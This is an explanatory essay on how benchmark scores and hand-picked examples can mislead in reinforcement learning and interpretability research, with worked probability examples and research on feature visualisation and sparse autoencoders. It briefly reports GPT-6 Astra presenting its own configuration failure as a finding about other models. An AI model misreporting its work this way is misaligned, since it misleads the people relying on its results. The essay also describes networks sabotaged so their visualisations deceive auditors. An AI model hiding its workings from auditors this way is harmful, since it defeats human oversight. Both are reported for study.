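In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, such as points in a video game. The reward is a built-in measure of success, so researchers have always had a score to report. Papers and talks also featured videos of agents that had learned to play or to run, which did a lot to make the research famous.

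The weakness in reinforcement learning experiments was that researchers ran them too few times. Training involves random choices generated from a starting number called a seed, and the same algorithm can do well with one seed and badly with another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one standard algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages were so far apart that they looked like results from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant.

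At the time, researchers normally used five runs or fewer, and some reported only the best few of a larger number. A paper could therefore report an improvement that was due only to luck. A learning curve from a few favourable runs is in effect an illustrative example, even though it is quantitative.

In 2019, Joelle Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, led the introduction of a reproducibility checklist for authors at the NeurIPS conference, with items for the number of runs and some measure of their variation. But Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that many papers still compared averages over a handful of runs without reporting the uncertainty, and that some published conclusions changed when they accounted for it.

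### The limits of benchmark scores

Current AI models' results can depend heavily on details that a score leaves out. The ARC Prize Foundation made ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games in OpenAI's video, and tests models on it. Testing requires software that passes each game position to the model and sends back its moves. With the foundation's standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A second version, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

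In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% at best with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapter. At the same level of reasoning effort, the adapter raised its score from 54.8% to 99.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, but also needed the adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. With the standard software it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

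Both numbers are correct. The standard setup treats all models alike, and the adapter gives a better idea of what this model can do when its memory works as its makers intended. But 30 points is a large difference, and someone who read only "100%" wouldn't know which setup produced it.

An accurate score can also be a poor guide to what people care about. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

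*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had offered some reasons for such gaps a few weeks earlier. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. In the previous round of the test, which the paper describes, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch's own test has limits too. The October round used only 11 tasks, so one or two could move the average noticeably. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because one model could usually do it, which lowered the average.

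Rankings also conflict. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. Some benchmarks are faulty. Of the eight that Epoch looked at in one batch of reviews, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not get enough information about the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

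Examples are useful here because they can show what an average leaves out. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This example shows what was wrong with the work much more clearly than a score of 65%. Because readers also have the score, they don't have to guess from the example how good the work was overall.

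### Subject matter and custom

Some of the difference between interpretability and these other areas is unavoidable. ImageNet's organisers could withhold the correct labels because people had supplied them, and games have built-in scores. Explanations of a trained network can't be checked against known correct answers in this way, so a contest like ImageNet's is possible only for specially built networks. Interpretability researchers also have to show that an explanation is faithful as well as that it makes sense, while a topic model's word lists only have to make sense.

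But the lack of a right answer can't be the whole explanation, since image generation and topic modelling lacked one too. Researchers in those areas found narrower questions they could test, such as whether people can spot a word that doesn't belong in a topic. Some of the metrics they chose were badly wrong, which supports the warning about premature metrics. They discovered this by checking the metrics against human judgement or on cases where they knew which model should score higher. If they had gone back to judging image generators by selected pictures, a model that had memorised its training set would have looked best.

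The most useful habits from these areas are drawing examples at random, showing failures along with successes, reporting how many outputs someone looked at, and repeating the experiment with different seeds. None of these requires knowing the right answer. They are as easy to apply to heatmaps and neurons as to generated faces, and they take far less work than a user study, so when a paper on an explanation method omits them, the reason is custom.

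Customs can change fairly quickly. Reinforcement learning got its checklist within two years of the paper by Henderson and colleagues. In interpretability, the share of papers that relied on examples alone was already falling between 2016 and 2020, although networks had not become any easier to understand.

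## Match the claim to what the examples could show

Until those customs change, readers have to work out how much a paper's examples support its claim. The first step is to write the claim in one plain sentence and ask whether any set of examples could establish it. This takes some care, because even a short caption like "This is a dog detector", the likely caption for unit 143 of GoogLeNet, could mean at least five things.

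| Kind of claim | What it would mean for unit 143 | What a few chosen successes establish |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one neuron in this network responds to dogs' heads | The claim itself, if one case holds up |
| Frequency | Most images that strongly activate the neuron show dogs | Only that the share is above zero |
| Universality | The neuron activates for every dog and for nothing else | Almost nothing, while one counterexample refutes it |
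| Comparison | Feature visualisation describes this neuron better than another method does | Nothing about how often each method does better |
| Cause | The network uses this neuron to recognise dogs | Only that dogs and high activation occur together |

### One good case, and what it leaves open

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains a good example of an existence claim. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing or replacing those features changed the probabilities for the line's last word. One poem is enough to show that this model sometimes prepares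 a rhyme in advance.

The intervention matters here because a picture that looks like a dog's head does not confirm that a neuron detects one. It also matters that the result was surprising. Morcos and Leavitt consider proof of existence a weak result unless there was strong reason to expect the opposite, and there was some reason to expect a model that produces one word at a time to improvise.

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and "a biased sample", and report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they write that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps, which is a claim about frequency that case studies can't support. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. This figure may understate how often the model plans because, as they point out,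 their tool may have missed the features in the other half.

A method can produce many good examples even if it rarely succeeds. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which meant that, by GPT-4's scoring, they accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. A paper could draw all its examples from these successes. Without the full set of scores, which OpenAI released, readers would not know that the successes cover only about one neuron in 300 and that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

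A universal claim is the easiest kind to refute, because one counterexample is enough. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluates GPT-4's explanations as claims that a neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to some concept. If a photograph of a dog failed to activate unit 143, that would refute "all", and a strong response to a picture without a dog would refute "only". But few researchers mean their labels this strictly. If they mean "mostly", the claim is about frequency, and a single counterexample counts as only one failure. It helps to settle which they mean before looking for counterexamples.

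### Causal claims made by accident

Top-activating examples provide only correlational evidence, but researchers who rely on them often unintentionally imply causation because many ordinary verbs suggest it.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what the method behind each claim could support. They placed each claim on a three-step scale. The lowest step covers associations, and the middle step covers the average effect of changing something in the model. The highest step covers what would have happened on a particular input if the model's activations had been different, as well as claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique.

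The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of cases, usually by one step. For example, researchers replaced some activations, saw the output change, and wrote that they had found "the circuit", although other circuits might produce the same behaviour. In 12% of cases the wording was two steps too strong, as when researchers trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" a concept.

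These percentages are uncertain. A language model did the main classification, with some human checks, and when seven models repeated the task from a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The meaning of "encodes" is also unsettled. The instructions for classifying claims put it on the highest step, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a statement of association. They also stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were wrong. Still, an author can write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit", or "a probe can predict" instead of "the model encodes", without running another experiment.

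### How much four good pictures are worth

Chosen examples are most misleading about frequency. Suppose researchers try a saliency method on 100 images and print four good heatmaps. A reader can't tell from these whether the method gives a good heatmap for 90% of images or only 5%, because even at 5% the researchers would expect about five good ones to choose from.

Assume that the method succeeds on each image with the same probability $p$, independently of the other images. The number of successes, $X$, then has a binomial distribution:

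$$P(X = k) = \binom{100}{k} p^k (1-p)^{100-k}.$$

The authors can fill their figure whenever $X$ is at least 4. For the method that succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of this is one minus the chances of zero, one, two and three successes:

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - (0.006 + 0.031 + 0.081 + 0.140) \approx 0.74.$$

For the method that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance is almost exactly 1. The figure is therefore only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as likely with the better method. A reader who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give the better one a probability of about 57%.

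If the authors had instead drawn four images at random, the probability that all four heatmaps were good would be $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ for the better method and $0.05^4$, or about 6 in a million, for the worse one. That result is $(0.9/0.05)^4 = 18^4$, or about 105,000, times as likely under the better method. The printed pictures could be identical whether the authors drew them at random or not, so the difference in evidence comes entirely from how they selected them.

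The number of images the authors tried matters just as much:

| Images tried | Chance of at least four good heatmaps, 5% method | Same chance, 90% method | Factor favouring the 90% method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.66 | 105,000 |
| 20 | 0.016 | almost 1 | 63 |
| 50 | 0.24 | almost 1 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.74 | almost 1 | 1.35 |
| 200 | 0.99 | almost 1 | 1.01 |

The first row is the same as the random draw because authors who try four images and show all four haven't selected among them. If a paper doesn't say how many images its authors tried, the reader can't tell which row applies.

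The independence assumption rarely holds exactly, because a method that fails on one photograph of a boat will probably fail on similar ones. In the extreme case, where all the images succeed or fail together, four good heatmaps are no stronger evidence than one, and the factor is $0.9/0.05 = 18$ whether or not the authors chose them. Neither 1.35 nor 105,000 should therefore be applied to a real paper, though the gap between them shows how much selection can weaken the evidence. The calculation also counts a heatmap as "good" if it merely looks right, so even a random sample measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

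*When Samples Are Strategically Selected* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) studies the general problem of judging from samples that someone else has selected. In its main illustration, a university department head has time to read only a few of a job candidate's papers, and a colleague who supports the candidate picks them. Suppose each candidate has written 50 papers, and each paper has a 95% chance of being good if the candidate is strong and a 5% chance if the candidate is weak. The colleague can almost always find a good paper by a strong candidate, and can find one by a weak candidate 92% of the time, so the head learns very little from seeing one good paper.

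Selection can also make an example more informative. Suppose 5% of a strong candidate's papers are good, compared with 0.5% of a weak candidate's. The colleague can then find a good paper 92% of the time for the strong candidate and 22% of the time for the weak one. The head would learn much less from a paper picked at random, which would usually be poor for either candidate. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021), an economics paper, likewise finds that the best results from a larger sample may be more or less informative than random ones, depending on how the results are distributed. One chosen success is therefore fairly good evidence for a method of doing something very difficult, such as working out a complete circuit, if bad methods hardly ever succeed by luck, but it is poor evidence if almost any method will occasionally produce an attractive picture.

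Zhang and colleagues also suggest fixing this by adding a requirement unrelated to quality, such as that the 42nd letter of the paper must be a vowel. A reviewer could do something similar with heatmaps. If the authors have numbered their images from 1 to 100, the reviewer could ask for four good heatmaps from the ten images whose numbers end in 7. Under the same assumptions, the 90% method can almost always produce them, but the 5% method can do so only about once in a thousand times. The reviewer has to choose the digit late enough that the authors can't prepare for it.

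The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. Many papers print heatmaps from a new method beside those from an older one, on images where the new method looks better. Suppose the new method is much worse, succeeding on 50% of images while the old one succeeds on 90%. If their successes are independent, the new method succeeds where the old one fails on $0.5 \times 0.1 = 5\%$ of images. Authors who try 100 images therefore have a 74% chance of finding at least four on which the worse method wins. Both methods probably fail on difficult images, which would make such wins rarer, but a side-by-side figure still can't show which method is better overall. Authors can show that only by running both methods on images they chose without looking at the results, and reporting how often each one succeeded.

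### Three levels of evaluation

If examples can't support a claim, the paper needs another kind of evidence. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a rule for choosing it: "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution". The paper describes three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

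An application-grounded evaluation tests the explanations on the real task, with the people who would do it. If researchers claim that their heatmaps help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should make diagnoses with them. When the full task would take too long, the experts can do part of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the explanations with ones written by people. Without that comparison, a small improvement may look impressive even though a short explanation from a colleague would have helped more.

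A human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, so members of the public can take part. It suits general claims, such as that people understand one form of explanation faster than another when they have little time. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The intruder test for topic models is a human-grounded evaluation.

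In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few rules it contains, without involving people. This makes sense when earlier experiments have shown that people find that kind of explanation helpful, when the method is still immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. The evaluation is weaker if nobody has checked the proxy, as with some scores for image generators.

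Under this standard, researchers don't always need the most demanding test. If they claim only that their method produces shorter rules, they can count the rules. If they claim that the shorter rules help bank staff spot unfair loan decisions, they have to test them with bank staff. They could not support either claim with four attractive heatmaps.

The levels are less helpful for claims about faithfulness. When participants choose the better of two explanations, they may well choose the more plausible one, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this test as a quantitative check of face validity. Even a successful test with experts would not show that an explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. "Unit 143 detects dogs" is a claim about the inside of a network, so it needs tests that target the network's internals.

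### The dog neuron, from suggestion to use

Räuker and colleagues rank evaluations of this kind of claim by strength. The weakest is to observe that a method suggests a description. A stronger one is to derive a prediction from the description and test that prediction. The strongest is to use the description to do something useful with the model.

Someone who looks at the picture of unit 143 and says "that looks like a dog's head" has reached only the lowest level. They based the description on the picture, so they cannot also use the picture to test it.

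To reach the next level, a researcher could predict that the neuron activates more reliably for photographs with dogs than for those without, and run a set of labeled photographs through the network. The value of this test depends heavily on which photographs the researcher chooses. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron linked to masculine words. In the model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and the researcher couldn't tell which from any sentence in that data. The researcher would need a sentence about a doctor who isn't a man or a man who isn't a doctor.

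One rival description of unit 143 is that it responds to eyes with curved edges around them on any animal. A hundred portraits of dogs would fit both descriptions. A dog photographed from behind or the face of an owl would help to tell them apart. A successful test would support the description only for the kinds of images it included. Räuker and colleagues warn that extending an interpretation beyond the data used to validate it is risky.

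A second prediction is about the neuron's effect on the network. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, removing it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. A clear drop in performance would be good evidence that the neuron contributes. No drop would be harder to interpret, because other neurons might do the same job. Morcos and Leavitt describe the "sentiment neuron", which responds to whether a text is positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019, the network remained almost as good at labeling sentiment. The label correctly described the neuron's activity, but the network did not depend on the neuron.

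At the top level, researchers have used descriptions of a network's parts to design images that fool it, to edit it with predictable effects on its behaviour, and to reverse-engineer how it works. Räuker and colleagues also favour a test in which one person plants a flaw in a network and another tries to find it with an interpretability method. A researcher might use unit 143's label to predict which photographs the network will mistake for dogs, then weaken the neuron and see whether those mistakes disappear without new ones appearing. This would be hard to do with a badly wrong label.

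But a useful description may still be incomplete. Joshi and colleagues discuss steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its activations, for example to make it refuse more requests. If this works, they have found a way to control refusals, but they have not shown that the model uses that pattern to represent refusal. The pattern may mix several concepts, and other patterns may work equally well. The ranking reflects an engineer's priorities, and a scientist who wants to know exactly what unit 143 does may learn more from a well-designed prediction than from a successful repair.

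### Writing a hypothesis that could fail

A prediction tests a hypothesis only if some possible result would count against it. Morcos and Leavitt show how to reach such a prediction by improving one hypothesis in four steps. Their example concerns feature-selective neurons in general, which respond much more to one feature than to others, but each step has an equivalent for the dog neuron.

Nobody could refute the statement that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function, because it is unclear what it would mean for them not to be. The claim "Unit 143 is central to how the network understands dogs" has the same problem.

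The next version is that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons, such as one that responds to dogs. This prediction could fail, but it is only about whether such neurons exist. It doesn't specify how many would turn up by chance, and they might exist even if selectivity were unimportant.

The third version predicts the result of an experiment. If selectivity in single neurons is necessary for the network to reach its best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower that accuracy. Removing unit 143, the dog neuron, should make the network less accurate on dogs.

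The strongest test checks a predicted pattern of damage against a rival explanation. If a neuron detects a feature, removing it should hurt accuracy on images that contain the feature, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network instead relies on features spread over many neurons, removing a suitable combination of activity across neurons should do more damage than removing single neurons. For example, removing unit 143 should hurt accuracy on dogs more than on cars, and more than removing a neuron that responds only slightly to dogs. If removing a combination does far more harm, "dog detector" is a poor name for one neuron, even if its top images all show dogs.

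Morcos and Leavitt say that the final pair of experiments separates necessity from sufficiency. This is doubtful, because both experiments remove something, and the same paper argues earlier that removing single neurons can't show whether selectivity is sufficient. Removing neurons from a finished network also can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place, so even a clear hypothesis can need a different experiment from the obvious one. To study whether networks need to learn selective neurons, Morcos and Leavitt had trained networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from favouring particular classes, and found that the networks largely managed without selective neurons.

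Researchers can also weaken a hypothesis after seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has visibly failed and nobody can quietly replace it with a milder one. For unit 143, a researcher might write down in advance that the neuron must pass a stated activation level on at least 80% of dog photographs and on no more than 5% of the others. The 80% is arbitrary, and a lenient threshold would prove little, but readers can see it and object to it. (They will also want to know how many photographs there were, since 80% of five is weak evidence.)

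*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same discipline to the claim that when a language model explains its own answer, the explanation depends on the particular cue in the prompt that influenced the answer. Before giving any results, the paper states what would support or refute this claim. It also distinguishes the claim from the much weaker one that the model's activations contain information about the cue, which is likely to be true simply because the cue is in the prompt. The paper concludes only that the favourable statistics were not enough to show that such explanations have access to the cue, and does not claim that they lack it.

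## Find out how the examples were chosen, and look at the rest

*Feature Visualization* shows, soon after the misleading picture, that "dog detector" is a poor name for unit 143. The article repeats the optimisation with an extra term that rewards differences between the images in a set. Some of the new images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards, so neither the eyes nor the direction of the curve in the original picture is necessary to activate the neuron. It seems to respond mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activate it are broadly consistent with this, and one shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble a dog's coat.

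The first picture was a real output of the method, and the researchers corrected the impression it gave by looking at more outputs. So to judge an example, a reader needs to know which other outputs the authors could have shown.

Before publishing an example, authors choose a neuron or feature, often from thousands, and the inputs to print with it, which they usually take from the very top of its activation range. They also choose the dataset that supplies the inputs and the settings of the explanation method. Ten candidate neurons, three datasets and four settings give 120 possible figures, and a paper may print only one.

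The settings are the easiest choice to overlook. For most of its images, *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 optimisation steps, and at each step it shifted, rescaled and slightly rotated the image. The article lists these settings, but it also says that one of the main techniques made the images "seem a lot better". Researchers need such adjustments because they get mostly noise without them. But if they adjust a method until its pictures look sensible, a sensible picture is weak evidence that the method is faithful. The article also warns that the extra term that corrected the impression of unit 143 can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes.

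### What best-case examples do to a field

In their survey, Räuker and colleagues call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" in interpretability research. One harm is that readers overestimate the methods. They cite a dozen works in which a method did well on only a fraction of the examples.

Judging methods by their best examples can also misdirect research. Some of a network's computations are probably easier for people to understand than others. Suppose one method can link a feature only to a single neuron, while another can link it to a weighted combination of neurons. The second method is strictly more general, because a single neuron is the simplest combination. But if researchers judge both methods by their best figures, they will be comparing them on easy cases, where the extra generality makes no difference. The field may then keep refining methods that explain only simple mechanisms.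 Räuker and colleagues suggest that this could happen but do not measure it. They want researchers to test methods on neurons or tasks chosen at random or for their difficulty, and to say when a method works only in limited cases.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote that survey, has made the same complaint about *Feature Visualization*. The images at the top of the article are easy to describe. Casper compared them with arbitrary visualisations from a deep layer of another network, which OpenAI had published online, and found those much less clear. He also objected to the article's discussion of a neuron whose images supposedly show cats, foxes and cars. To him, the cars looked more like pool tables. He agreed that the neuron might well respond to this mixture, but said the pictures did not show that the description was complete.

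The comparison is not entirely fair, since the unclear images came from a different network. The article also already addresses much of the criticism. Its appendix shows a visualisation of every channel in GoogLeNet, so readers can draw their own random sample. It notes that optimisation generally yields one extreme example, whereas a dataset can show what activates a neuron to different degrees. It describes its pictures of random combinations of neurons as "hand-picked for interpretability", and says that feature visualisation alone will never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

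Casper accepts that a striking opening figure helps readers, and admits that he has used the most favorable examples himself. His main objection is to papers that build their argument from one chosen example after another. The article says that random combinations of neurons seem interpretable less often than single neurons do, but it gives no rate for either, although a reader could count them using the appendix.

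### One neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They report that a neuron's activations can seem to represent one simple concept when they actually represent something much more complex. The pattern can also differ between datasets, so someone who used only one dataset could label the neuron confidently and see no sign of a problem.

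Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, can create the same illusion. So a clear theme among the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly doesn't show that the neuron is a natural unit of meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets. Sentences with similar meanings tend to produce similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will probably have something in common. Each dataset also covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, so the group at the far end differs from one dataset to another. Similarly, the northernmost towns in France have a lot in common, and so do the northernmost towns in Brazil, but someone who knew only the French towns might think "north" meant being close to Belgium.

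The remedy is to test a description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly does this for neurons that help a language model predict one particular next word. Its examples came from the Pile, a large text collection made up of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper suggests that neurons tied to one word may be less prone to the illusion, but that it could still occur.

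Two is a low minimum, and a single ranking of all the text can hide the problem. If one of the smaller collections activates a neuron only moderately, none of its sentences will reach the overall top ten, and nobody will see the different theme they might have suggested. It is safer to rank each collection separately and compare the lists.

### A feather neuron that looks like a donut neuron

Feature visualisations don't require choosing a dataset, but they still show only a neuron's most extreme behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that this may have little to do with how the neuron behaves otherwise. They built a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut when visualised.

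They began with two existing units, one that responds to feathers, with activation $F$, and one that responds to donuts, with activation $D$. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. This is easy, because those images start as random noise and never look much like photographs. The classifier's output $E$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. In simplified form, the activation of the new unit is

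$$A = \rho\left(F - k(1-E)\right) + \rho\left(D - kE\right),$$

where $k$ is a very large number and $\rho$ replaces negative values with zero. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the second term is zero and $A = F$. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so the first term is zero and $A = D$. The optimisation therefore only ever encounters the donut unit.

The researchers repeated this for every unit in the network's last layer, which let them shuffle the whole layer's visualisations or make units' visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. The small classifier's occasional mistakes lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique needed no classifier. Visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added components that stay inactive below that level. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in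 one layer of another network look almost identical, with no change in accuracy.

These networks had been sabotaged, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this may rarely happen in practice. Such sabotage would matter most to an outside auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide.

They also tested an ordinary network, GoogLeNet. They fed its visualisation for a class, such as "cat", back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

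This test covered the units in the last layer of one network, so it doesn't show that every feature visualisation is misleading. Some mismatch in the earliest layers, which respond to things like edges, would be harmless. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, and a picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate them roughly as images of cats do.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the problem is a general one. Take an image of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and two possible neurons:

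$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1. The proof shows that for neural networks in general, someone who knows only the two extremes cannot be sure of predicting a neuron's activation any better than by always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, and a typical trained neuron may be easier to predict. It therefore makes sense to use feature visualisations, combined with real inputs, to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

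### The dogs that a dog neuron misses

Even real inputs from the right dataset can mislead if they all come from the top of the activation range. Suppose unit 143 did respond mainly to dogs. Precision and recall would describe how well the label fits. Precision is the share of activating photographs that show dogs, and recall is the share of all dog photographs that activate the unit.

Imagine a collection of 100,000 photographs, of which 10,000 show dogs. The results might look like this, with each row including the photographs in the rows above it:

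| Activation | Photographs | Photographs of dogs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 | 500 | 495 | 99% | 5% |
| At least 4 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 85% | 17% |
| Above 0 | 12,000 | 4,200 | 35% | 42% |

A figure with the top nine images would almost certainly show nine dogs. Yet about two thirds of the photographs that activate the neuron contain no dog, and 58% of the dog photographs do not activate it at all. A reader could find the photographs without dogs by looking further down the list of activating images. The dog photographs that don't activate the neuron are not on that list, so the reader would have to take a collection of dog photographs and check how many activate it.

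Precision also depends on the dataset. If someone removed 90% of the dogs at random and kept everything else, about 170 dogs and the same 300 other photographs would reach an activation of 4. Precision at that level would fall from 85% to 36%, although the neuron had not changed. Recall would stay at 17%.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a real case of this pattern. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a very small language model and found a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. The share was 98% where the activation was above 5, and only 25% where it was barely above zero. The feature also missed some Arabic. In one sample it did not respond to five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a different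 feature did. Bricken and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" this feature and a few others because they were easy to analyse.

Simple rules can identify Arabic script, but most features have no such rule. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated something close to recall without one. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, ten of them from the top of its activation range. They gave these texts to a language model, without any description of the feature, and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

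They applied this to 2,061 features from an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. These features had coherent examples that would have looked good in a paper. A feature labeled "harmful requests" could have such examples and still miss too many harmful requests to be useful for detecting them.

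The language model might have written poor imitations, so the researchers checked 62 texts that had failed to activate their intended feature. They mixed these with real activating examples and texts written for unrelated features, without telling the annotators which was which. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's displayed examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. At least one annotator was also an author, but the blinding makes this less concerning.

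The 82 features are about 6% of the interpretable ones, so low sensitivity was uncommon among them. But Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and removed about four fifths of them because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Nobody knows how sensitive the removed features are. One known cause of low sensitivity is that features can divide up a topic. For example, a "maths" feature may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a separate "algebra" feature responds to it.

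Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, question whether size is the reason. They used SAEs that allow only a fixed number of features, $k$, to be active at once, and checked whether a feature that responded to a text also responded to a paraphrase. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rarer features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Changing the size of the SAE made hardly any difference.

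The two papers conflict, since Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active features had higher sensitivity on average. The papers used different kinds of SAE and different new texts, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Huang and colleagues also point out that some features may respond to particular wording, in which case a paraphrase should switch them off. Still, both papers found features that respond to some texts and miss others with much the same meaning.

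### How to draw a fair sample

Authors can avoid most of these problems by writing down a sampling rule before they look at any outputs. The rule should specify which neurons or features are eligible, how many to draw, which datasets to use, and what will count as a failure. The authors then make the selection with a random number generator. If they publish its seed, anyone can check that they did not keep drawing until they got a good set.

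The human evaluation in *Towards Monosemanticity* is a good model. After presenting hand-picked features, Bricken and colleagues tested whether the typical SAE feature is easier to interpret than the typical neuron. The SAE had 4,096 features, and they reported excluding 168 that never activated and 292 that almost never did, which left 3,636. Readers need such a number to know what the results describe.

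They also sampled from the whole activation range, because many neurons seem to have one meaning at the top of the range and several lower down. They divided the range for each feature or neuron, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from these. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, then rated them without being told whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron.

Jermyn first had to form an interpretation of the feature or neuron. It could earn up to five points for how well it fitted the text that activated the feature most strongly, up to three for how well it fitted the feature's effect on the model's next word, and up to three each for confidence and specificity, for a maximum of 14. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means he could not suggest what a typical neuron represented.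 The higher intervals fitted the interpretations better than the lower ones.

This is much stronger evidence about typical features than the Arabic example, but Jermyn was the only rater and had a stake in the result. More raters from outside the team would help with that. An experienced rater may also be able to tell SAE features from neurons by how they look, and the scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Hidden controls would show whether the raters could tell good matches from bad ones. Tian and colleagues used 16 texts written for unrelated features as controls, and their annotators rated all of them "unrelated" or "weakly related".

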